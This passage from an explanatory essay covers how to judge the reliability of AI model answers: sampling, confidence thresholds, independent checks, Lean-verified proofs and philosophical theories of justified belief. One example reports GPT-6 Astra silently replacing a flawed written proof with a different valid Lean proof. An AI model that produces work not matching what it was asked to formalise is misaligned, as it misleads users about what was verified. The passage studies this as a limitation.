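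The paper calls the reliability level a lower bound on how often the most frequent answer will be right, and suggests that 50 to 100 checks are enough. But the conformal theorem applies to a miss rate that the evaluator fixes beforehand, and the reliability level is calculated from the checks. If the most frequent answer is right 95% of the time, 50 checks produce a level above 95% in about 28% of tests. An evaluator who needs a lower bound should use one of the confidence intervals described earlier.

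The theorem holds for any model, including one that is always wrong, but only because the set may grow without limit. If the model never produces the right answer to 20% of questions, no list of its answers can contain the right one 90% of the time. Mouzouni acknowledges this and reports separate results for solvable questions, where the sets contained the right answer more than 93% of the time for every model and benchmark.

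Repeated sampling can also make a wrong answer look more certain. Suppose a model gives the right answer to one question 70% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise. The most frequent of ten answers is right about 90% of the time. If the model gives the right answer only 30% of the time, the most frequent of ten is right about 10% of the time, and even less often with a larger sample. Agreement among ten answers therefore shows that the model is consistent, but the customer needs other evidence to know whether the answer is right.

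### Withholding doubtful answers

The company doesn't have to deliver every answer. In selective answering, the system withholds an answer when its confidence is too low and perhaps passes the question to a person. The relevant error rate is then the share of wrong answers among those it delivers. With the three confidence bins from the company's test, the company has these choices:

| Rule | Answers delivered per 1,000 | Wrong answers delivered | Error rate among delivered answers |
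|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver everything | 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% |
| Withhold the 80% bin | 950 | 13 | 1.4% |
| Deliver only the 99% bin | 800 | 8 | 1.0% |

The first 50 withheld answers include 7 wrong ones, so the company loses about six right answers for each error it avoids. The next 150 include only 5 wrong ones, so it loses 29 right answers for each error avoided. If a wrong answer costs the company 20 times as much as passing a question to a person, withholding saves money when the chance of error is above 1 in 20. The error rate was above that in the 80% bin, where 14% of answers were wrong, but not in the 96% bin, where about 3% were.

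Under the strictest scoring rule, which counts every missing answer as a failure, the company's score would fall from 98% to 79% even though the error rate among delivered answers halved.

An evaluator can use the size of a conformal set to measure doubt. Kumar and colleagues found that LLaMA-13B was much more accurate on questions whose set contained a single option than on questions in general, and they suggest that a disease-screening program should send its most uncertain predictions to a person. But no rule based on the model's confidence can remove confident mistakes. Eight of the 20 errors in the company's test are in the top bin, and tax answers in that bin would still be wrong 9% of the time in use. An evaluator who picks the best-looking threshold also needs new questions to estimate its error rate, just as when choosing among versions of a model.

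### An independent check

Another source of information about a single answer is a check on that answer by a person, a program or a second model. Suppose a check passes 99% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Applied to the company's million answers, it gives these results:

| | Passed | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 980,000 correct answers | 970,200 | 9,800 |
| 20,000 wrong answers | 2,000 | 18,000 |

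Of the 972,200 answers that pass, 2,000 are wrong, or about 0.2%. In the notation used earlier for graders, with a false-fail rate a of 1% and a false-pass rate b of 10%, Bayes' rule gives

P(wrong, given a pass) = p·b / [ p·b + (1 − p)(1 − a) ]

The check catches nine in ten wrong answers, which reduces the error rate about tenfold. Nearly two-thirds of the answers it stops are wrong, so a person who reviews them will not waste much time.

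The 0.2% is also an average for one group. Among tax questions, where 10% of answers are wrong to begin with, the same check leaves an error rate of 1.1%.

A second check with the same two rates would lower the overall rate to about 0.02% if its mistakes were unrelated to the first's. If it missed exactly the same wrong answers, the rate would stay at 0.2%. Mistakes that the check shares with the model do even more harm. If the checking model had also learned the false claims behind half of the 20,000 wrong answers, as in the earlier example of a grader, it would pass 11,000 of them instead of 2,000, and the error rate among passed answers would rise to 1.1%.

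The best checks on a single answer use information that doesn't come from the model. A calculator can confirm a sum, and a published table can confirm a drug dose. Asking the same model again is the weakest check, because a model that learned a false claim will usually repeat it.

### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematical proofs can be checked much more strictly. People or AI models can write a theorem and its proof as code in the programming language Lean. A small core program, called the kernel, then checks whether every step follows from the rules of logic. The result doesn't depend on how often the proof's author is wrong.

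On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 mathematical problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, so OpenAI published results on about 9% of the problems. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean.

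One day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had a Lean proof. OpenAI also revised 14 others because of problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. That makes 17 manuscripts with a known flaw, or 2.4% of the 722. This is a minimum because it counts only the flaws found so far. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the majority without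 Lean proofs.

According to the Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a reader who wants to rely on one of the Lean proofs has to confirm that the code compiles, that Lean checks the file with the main theorem, and that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom check matters because an author can add a false axiom or mark a step as skipped. A tool called Comparator automates much of this. Its description on Reservoir, a directory of Lean software, guarantees that an accepted proof proves the same statement as a given reference file, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel's check. The guarantee assumes that the kernel has no bugs. Lean has had a kernel bug that could have let a false proof through, but Comparator can also run a second, separately written kernel, so a false proof would have to pass both checks.

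None of this shows that the statement in the code is the theorem the author meant. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call this "specification risk" and leave checking for it to people. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way of writing it in Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is harmless, since Lean would reject any proof of the false statement. A true statement that is easier to prove than the intended theorem is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it.

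A paper in OpenAI's release can come with Lean code even though Lean hasn't checked its main theorem. Xena Project counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them (13%) the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more.

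Even when the statement is right, Lean checks the proof in the code, not the one in the manuscript. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show this with the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a wrong proof, which factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this gives −1, but the correct value is 1. They asked GPT-6 Astra to turn the argument into Lean code, and it returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the code, so the theorem is true, but the written proof is still wrong.

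Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. In one lemma, the manuscript bounds a function's derivatives using four additional derivatives of another function, while the corresponding Lean code needs five. Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the manuscript's proof is correct. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. The mismatch hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it does matter to a mathematician who wants to reuse the lemma as the manuscript states it.

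Checking the statement can still be a large job. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The proof draws on more than 250,000 lines of code, but a reader who trusts Lean has to check only the roughly 5,600 lines that define what the theorem is about. By November 2026, the person who wrote the Xena Project post had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the list.

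## When test results justify believing a model

Very few of a model's answers come with a proof, so most people who rely on a model have little more than its test results. They have to decide whether those results are a good enough reason to believe it. Philosophers have long asked the same question about eyesight, memory and scientific instruments, and several have recently applied their theories to AI.

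### Reliable processes

According to process reliabilism, Alvin Goldman's 1979 theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, repeat Goldman's comparison with an espresso machine. After a good cup, the next is likely to be good too if the machine is reliable, but not if an unreliable machine made the first one by luck.

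Suppose the company's model tells a customer that a tax payment is due on a certain date, and the customer believes it. If the model is right 98% of the time, the belief is justified, even if this particular answer is wrong. The customer doesn't need to know about the test, because the justification comes from the model's reliability, not from evidence of it. If the test questions had leaked into the training data and the true error rate were 40%, customers would not be justified in believing the model, however good its test score. A test can therefore give the evaluator a reason to think that customers' beliefs are justified, but it doesn't make them justified.

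### What computational reliabilism adds to a test score

Nobody can follow all the steps by which a large program reaches its results. Durán and Formanek argue that researchers can still be justified in believing a computer simulation's results if they have good grounds for considering it reliable. These grounds include comparisons with measurements, agreement among differently built simulations, the simulation's record of past success, and the judgment of experts. Durán and Formanek call this theory computational reliabilism.

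Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the grounds into three types of reliability indicator:

- Technical performance includes accuracy, but also how developers collected the data, validated the program on new inputs and handled its errors. The Therac-25, a radiation machine, gave patients overdoses after its makers failed to test its software thoroughly. For the company, this type of indicator distinguishes a 98% score on a sound test from the same score on a contaminated one.
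- Scientific practice concerns whether the program's categories and methods fit established knowledge, and whether people who know the subject helped to build it. The company could have tax advisers check that the model works from current rules.
- Social scrutiny means that other people criticize the results and try to repeat them. When an AI system called BenevolentAI proposed the arthritis drug baricitinib for COVID-19, other doctors objected that it could weaken some patients' defenses against viruses. The researchers largely accepted this, and the debate clarified when to rely on the system's proposal.

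Durán's main example of a high score that doesn't justify believing a model is a 2016 program that sorted about 1,850 ID photos into criminals and non-criminals. Its AUC was 0.954, which means that, given a random photo from each group, it would rank the criminal's photo as the more likely criminal about 95% of the time. Durán instead takes it to mean that the program classified about 95% of the photos correctly. Durán argues that, however accurate the program was, its output could not justify calling anyone a criminal, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions that the program did not account for.

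A strict reliabilist can still judge the program by its accuracy and reject it. About 40% of the photos showed people whom the police wanted or courts had convicted. If only 1% of a city's people were criminals, and the program was right about 95% of criminals and 95% of everyone else, then among 10,000 people it would flag 95 criminals and 495 others. About 84% of its accusations would be false. On this view, the second and third types of indicator matter because they help to predict whether a program will be as accurate outside the test. Durán makes the stronger claim that no level of accuracy would be enough, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reliability is what justifies a belief.

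Grote, Genin and Sullivan argue in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that expert judgment and a record of successful use help justify believing a model only where a field already has settled standards for using such models, and that machine learning tends to unsettle those standards. For example, people disagree about how much judges should rely on algorithms that estimate the risk of reoffending. Computational reliabilism may therefore presuppose the understanding of these models that it is supposed to provide.

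The philosopher Paul Humphreys objected that a few very serious errors can destroy trust in a program without noticeably changing its error rate. He argued that people have grounds to stop considering a face recognition program reliable if it places one innocent person at a crime scene, even if its record is otherwise excellent. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) accepts that this is a real challenge. Durán traces such errors to a missing, incorrect or inadequate reliability indicator, and sets conditions for suspending or revising trust.

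The Ariane 5 rocket's guidance software included parts that had worked well on Ariane 4. But the new rocket's horizontal velocity was too large for the space the software allotted to store it, and the rocket destroyed itself soon after launch. The software's record of success came from a different rocket, and nobody had adequately checked that the software suited Ariane 5.

The company could also count dangerous errors separately. But if it finds none in 1,000 answers, the upper limit by the rule of three is still 3,000 in the million, so the company would need other evidence that such errors are rare.

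### Right answers without knowledge

In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, Vandenburgh (2023) argues that even a reliable model may not deserve trust. In one of his examples, a disease affects 2% of patients. A program that reports "healthy" for everyone is right about 98% of them, so by the reliabilist standard its users' beliefs are justified. Yet it misses every sick patient and gives doctors no information beyond the 2% rate they already knew.

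A useful program can even have a slightly higher error rate. Suppose another detector finds 90% of the sick patients and wrongly flags 2% of the healthy ones.

| Among 10,000 patients | Sick patients missed | Healthy patients flagged | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reports "healthy" | 200 | 0 | 2.0% |
| Finds 90% of the sick | 20 | 196 | 2.2% |

Philosophers have many examples of beliefs that are true and justified but are not knowledge. If a clock has stopped at 8:14 and someone looks at it at 8:14, they get the right time by luck. In another example, a bus causes a crash in a city where the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses. Blue Bus is probably to blame, but the 80% has no connection with this particular crash, and few people think a court should punish the company on that evidence alone.

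Vandenburgh compares some models to these cases. Alex DeGrave and colleagues studied a COVID-19 detector whose positive and negative training X-rays came from different collections. The detector used differences between the collections, such as the amount of space above a patient's shoulders. Even if such a detector is usually right, its answers depend partly on how the patient happened to stand.

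His first premise is that to trust a model is to accept its output as true without further inquiry. His second, which is the disputed one, is that people may stop inquiring and act on a belief only if they know it is true. He concludes that a model deserves trust only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct.

### The sensitivity and safety conditions

Two conditions on knowledge are meant to explain why someone who reads the correct time off a stopped clock doesn't know the time. The sensitivity condition is that a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. The safety condition, which Vandenburgh prefers, is that a belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been wrong, meaning that it is true in every situation close to the actual one in which the person holds the same belief.

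The stopped clock fails both conditions, because at 8:15 it would still have shown 8:14. But an answer can meet one condition without meeting the other. Suppose the model gives a customer the correct return period, 30 days.

| How the model gets the answer | Sensitive? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| It learned "30 days" in training, and the company never changes the period | No | Yes |
| It learned "30 days" in training, and the company changes the period often | No | No |
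| It reliably reads the current policy before answering | Yes | Yes |

In the first row, the model would still output 30 days if the period were 14 days, so the belief isn't sensitive, but it is safe because a policy change is a remote possibility. The model's error rate could be the same in all three rows.

The conditions also apply to the evaluator's beliefs about the error rate. Suppose the model answered all 1,000 test questions correctly. A model with a 1% error rate would have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of doing this, so the belief that the rate is below 1% is sensitive. The belief that it is below 0.1% is not, because a model with a 0.1% error rate would have a 37% chance of doing the same. Neither belief is sensitive if the grader would have passed any answer. Sensitivity is close to the idea of severe testing.

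To judge whether a belief is safe, an evaluator has to decide which situations are close to the actual one. Vandenburgh shows that a mathematical distance between inputs can't determine this. If a patient stands a few centimeters to the left, many pixels of the X-ray change even though the situation is almost the same. If a hacker replaces a healthy patient's X-ray with a copy of a sick patient's, the copy matches the sick patient's X-ray in every pixel, but the situation is very different and far-fetched.

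Vandenburgh suggests counting a situation as close if it is probable enough, given what the model reported. Suppose a detector mistakes SARS, a related disease, for COVID-19. In a hospital with 200 COVID-19 patients and one SARS patient, 1 in 201 of its positive results is wrong. With 50 SARS patients, 1 in 5 is wrong. Vandenburgh would say that even the correct diagnoses in the second hospital aren't knowledge, because each patient could easily have had SARS.

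On this interpretation, evaluators can partly measure safety by using the methods already described to estimate the error rate for one kind of output in one place. But Vandenburgh doesn't say how probable an error has to be before it counts as close. A chance of 1 in 5 is presumably too high and 1 in 201 may be acceptable, but it isn't clear whether the company's 1 in 50 is low enough.

Safety doesn't require a model to withstand every possible trick. People can recognize a zebra even though somebody could paint a mule to look like one, as long as nobody nearby is likely to do so. By the same reasoning, a hospital that keeps attackers out can still gain knowledge from an image classifier that an attacker could fool.

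An evaluator can also test directly for dependence on the wrong features. If a model recognizes gulls by the water behind them, it will call a warbler a gull when the warbler is in front of the same water. The company could change "30 days" to "14 days" in the policy that the model reads, leave everything else alone, and see whether the answer changes. Such pairs of inputs can reveal a fault that hardly affects the average error rate because the misleading combination is rare in use.

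### When justified belief is enough

Many decisions don't require knowing whether a model is right in any single case. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) mentions energy companies that use forecasts of sun and wind to plan backup supplies. They can plan sensibly because they know roughly how often the forecasts are wrong and what a mistake costs. Similarly, the company in the running example can set aside money for refunds if it knows that about 2% of its answers are wrong, even if it doesn't know which ones.

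In the Blue Bus example, an insurer may use the company's share of the buses to set a premium, because the premium covers many possible crashes. A court has to decide who caused one crash, so it needs evidence about that crash. Similarly, a customer who wants to know when a shop opens can act on a 98% chance that the model is right, but a nurse about to give a child a drug should look up the dose.

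This reply doesn't refute all of Vandenburgh's argument, which is about people who accept a model's output without further checks. He allows that others may use the output as one piece of evidence among several. But the reply does weaken the inference from "users don't know" to "users shouldn't act". Whether they should act depends on how much harm an error would do and how much effort checking would take. The detector that always reports "healthy" fails even by this standard, because its reports should never change a doctor's decision.

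### Narrow and broad descriptions of a process

Reliabilists have to say which process produced a belief, but the same process can be described in many ways. A customer who asked for a tax date could be described as consulting a language model, this particular model, this model about tax, or this model about a tax date. The previous section showed that error rates can differ greatly between these descriptions, so the choice of description affects the probability that an answer is right. For a reliabilist, it also determines whether the customer is justified in believing the answer. If justification requires 95% reliability, a model that is right on 98% of all questions but 90% of tax questions gives the customer a justified belief under one description and an unjustified one under another. Philosophers call this the generality problem.

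The detector that always reports "healthy" has the same problem. It is 98% reliable when described as a way of classifying patients, but always wrong when described as a way of classifying sick patients.

Grote and colleagues summarize Stefan Buijsman's proposal to measure reliability over a local range of circumstances similar to the actual one. The range has to be wide enough to show that the input and the right output go together for a reason. A single question is too narrow and the full million are too varied, but a reasonable range might be other wordings of the customer's question, together with questions about the dates of similar taxes. The evaluator still needs a measure of similarity, and Vandenburgh's X-ray example shows that an obvious measure can fail badly.

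A more practical answer is to decide how to describe the process before measuring its reliability. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) define the process of making a decision with AI help by the prediction task, the AI system and the rules for how the person consults it. The process then stays the same when the individual case or the qualified user changes. If employees review the model's answers before the company sends them, the process to test is the employee and the model together, which may be more or less reliable than the model alone.

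This removes some of the freedom, but "answering customers' questions" and "answering tax questions" are both tasks. The decision being made can often settle which one matters. The company needs the 2% because it is deciding whether to release the whole service, while a tax adviser who wants to use the service needs the 10%. The drawback of this solution is that justification then depends on what somebody wants to do with a belief as well as on how the belief arose.

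### Who checks the grader

The evaluator trusts the model because a grader marked its answers, and trusts the grader because people checked a sample of its marks. Those people may have relied on textbooks, or on experts whom nobody has tested. If every source must be checked against another before it can be trusted, the checking never ends.

A mistake high up in this chain can affect the final result. Suppose a model has a true error rate of 2.6%, and the company corrects its machine grader's marks by comparing a large random sample of them with human judgments. If the people wrongly reject 1% of correct answers and pass 1% of wrong ones, even a perfect correction only recovers the error rate by their standard:

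0.026 × 0.99 + 0.974 × 0.01 = 3.5%

The people are right 99% of the time, yet the estimate is more than a third too high.

A traditional reliabilist ends the regress at the first step, because a reliable process justifies its results even if nobody has shown that it is reliable. Durán and Formanek find this too permissive for science, because it can't explain why researchers spend so much effort on verification. They accept that a person can have justified beliefs by relying on a reliable program, but a researcher who claims that a method of checking the program is reliable has to give reasons. This produces a "retrospective reliability chain", and they admit that they can't say where it ends.

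Durán (2025) suggests another answer, that scientific claims support each other in a web instead of resting on one final check. An evaluator might compare the grader with people, the people with a published table, and the table with what the tax office actually charged. Any of these sources could be wrong, but a false answer would have to pass every check. This works only if the sources don't share mistakes.

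For many questions, the company can quite quickly check the answer against a fact that needs no further grader, such as whether a parcel arrived on the promised day. The regress is most troublesome for questions that only experts can judge and on which experts disagree.

### From a score to a claim about an ability

People often want to learn more from a test than an error rate, for example whether a model can reason about tax law. Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt validity theory, which psychologists developed to decide what an intelligence test or school exam shows about the person taking it. In the version they use, validity is a property of a particular conclusion drawn from a score, not of the test itself. A conclusion can be valid only together with further assumptions, which somebody has to support.

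They ask researchers to state the intended conclusion, list the conditions it needs, collect evidence for and against each condition, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. The table applies their main conditions to the running example.

| Type of inference | Conclusion about the company's model | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | It is wrong on about 2% of questions like those in the log | The test questions are independent of the model, a random sample and numerous enough |
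| Extrapolation | It does about as well on other sets of customers' questions | Results stay stable across related questions, and different ways of scoring tell a similar story |
| Conceptualization | It is good at answering customers' questions | The test captures the essentials of the task, and the scoring reflects success at it |
| Ability | It can reason about tax law | There is a tested theory of this ability, and the questions cover the behavior that the theory links to it |
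| Decision | The company should release it | The rule for release reflects costs and benefits, is fair to different groups and has no harmful wider effects |

The inferences build on each other, so a claim about an ability must meet the first three sets of conditions as well as its own. If one condition fails, strong evidence for the others can't make up for it.

Freiesleben and Zezulka apply the scheme to ImageNet, the image collection described earlier. Because accuracy fell on new pictures while the ranking of programs hardly changed, they accept conclusions about which program is better but not about how often any of them will be wrong. They also question the scoring. Each picture has one official label, although about 20% could reasonably have several, and a program is scored as correct if any of its five guesses matches that label. A program that guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger",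 "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" for a picture of a miniature schnauzer is therefore scored as correct.

Poor test results also justify a conclusion only under certain conditions. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models to predict six outcomes for 15-year-olds, such as their school grades. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score for any outcome was 0.23. The low scores may reflect limits in the data, which covered only 4,242 families, with 12,942 recorded features for each. Later interviews also found influences that the survey had missed, such as one child's strong network of support outside the family. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude only that predictions from the data usually available will probably be poor, not that nobody can predict how a young person's life will go.

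The conditions for ability claims are the hardest to meet with language models. Researchers have tested models for legal reasoning, moral sense and understanding of other people's thoughts. No established theory describes how such abilities work in a language model, and a test designed for people may not measure the same thing in a model. A tax exam might leave out part of the ability, such as noticing that a customer hasn't provided an essential fact. A model might also do well for an irrelevant reason, such as having seen the questions before. Until somebody develops and tests a theory, "it answered 98% of these tax questions correctly" is a much safer claim than "it can reason about tax law".

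### Whether justification needs insight into the model

Some philosophers and computer scientists think that no test score can replace understanding how a model reaches its answers. Grote and colleagues report Eamon Duede's argument that people rely on scientific instruments partly because they can assess the procedure behind a reading. Users can't assess a neural network in that way because the high-level rules it works by are hidden.

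Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that studying a model's internal workings can itself be a way of evaluating it. Two models may give the same answers in a test, one through sound computation and the other through a shortcut that will fail later. A score can't tell them apart, but an interpretation might. For this, the interpretation has to meet three standards:

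- It must be falsifiable, so that an experiment could prove it wrong. If changing the supposed cause of an error doesn't remove the error, the explanation was mistaken.
- It must be reproducible, so that researchers find the same mechanism again on other runs and other kinds of input.
- It must be predictive, so that it identifies inputs on which the model will fail before anyone has seen it fail.

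In one example, a model translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor", and researchers find a unit inside the model that causes the masculine form. If every doctor in their data is a man and every man is a doctor, they can't tell whether the unit responds to doctors, which would suggest bias, or to men. They could distinguish the two explanations by testing a sentence about a man who works as a nurse.

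Lee and colleagues' argument is mostly about what interpretation could become, because none of the four families of current methods they rate clearly meets all three standards. Maps of what a model attends to meet none of them. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features, fail on reproducibility. In one case, a feature that researchers had linked to refusing requests in chats did not carry over to ordinary web text. But when medical experts corrected the intermediate concepts in a model that assessed knee X-rays, its performance improved significantly.

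Durán replies to demands for transparency that showing how a program produced an output doesn't show that the output is right. Using the program's own functions to justify its results is circular. Full transparency about the criminality program would reveal which facial features it used, but it wouldn't show that faces have anything to do with crime. Humphreys had also pointed out a practical obstacle in 2004. These programs are useful because they carry out more steps than people can follow, so insisting that somebody follow every step would mean giving them up.

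The reply works against the view that an explanation is enough to justify belief, but it is less effective against using explanations as evidence. Durán concedes in a note that one could compare the features a program uses with what experts know about the subject. Doctors who learn that a COVID-19 detector relies on the part of the image above the shoulders have a good reason to distrust it, however well it scores. But the tools that produce such explanations need testing too. Grote and colleagues cite research showing that leading tools can disagree with each other, be plainly wrong, or be deliberately fooled, so checking explanations leads to the same kind of regress as checking graders.

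Vandenburgh describes a way to combine the two approaches. DeGrave and colleagues used explanations of the COVID-19 detector to find suspicious background features, then made images that paired healthy lungs with backgrounds from COVID-19 patients. The detector did worse on these images, so an ordinary test confirmed the problem that the explanations had suggested.

The test is necessary because an explanation can also raise a false alarm. In another of Vandenburgh's examples, a program has to report whether x is 0 or 1, and it also receives an irrelevant number y, which is 0 or 1 as well. It calculates

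z = x + 0.3xy

and reports 1 if z is above 0.5. An explanation of its output when both numbers are 1 would reasonably list y as a factor, which looks like a fault. But z is 0 whenever x is 0, and either 1 or 1.3 whenever x is 1. The program is right on all four possible inputs, and an evaluator could confirm this by trying them.
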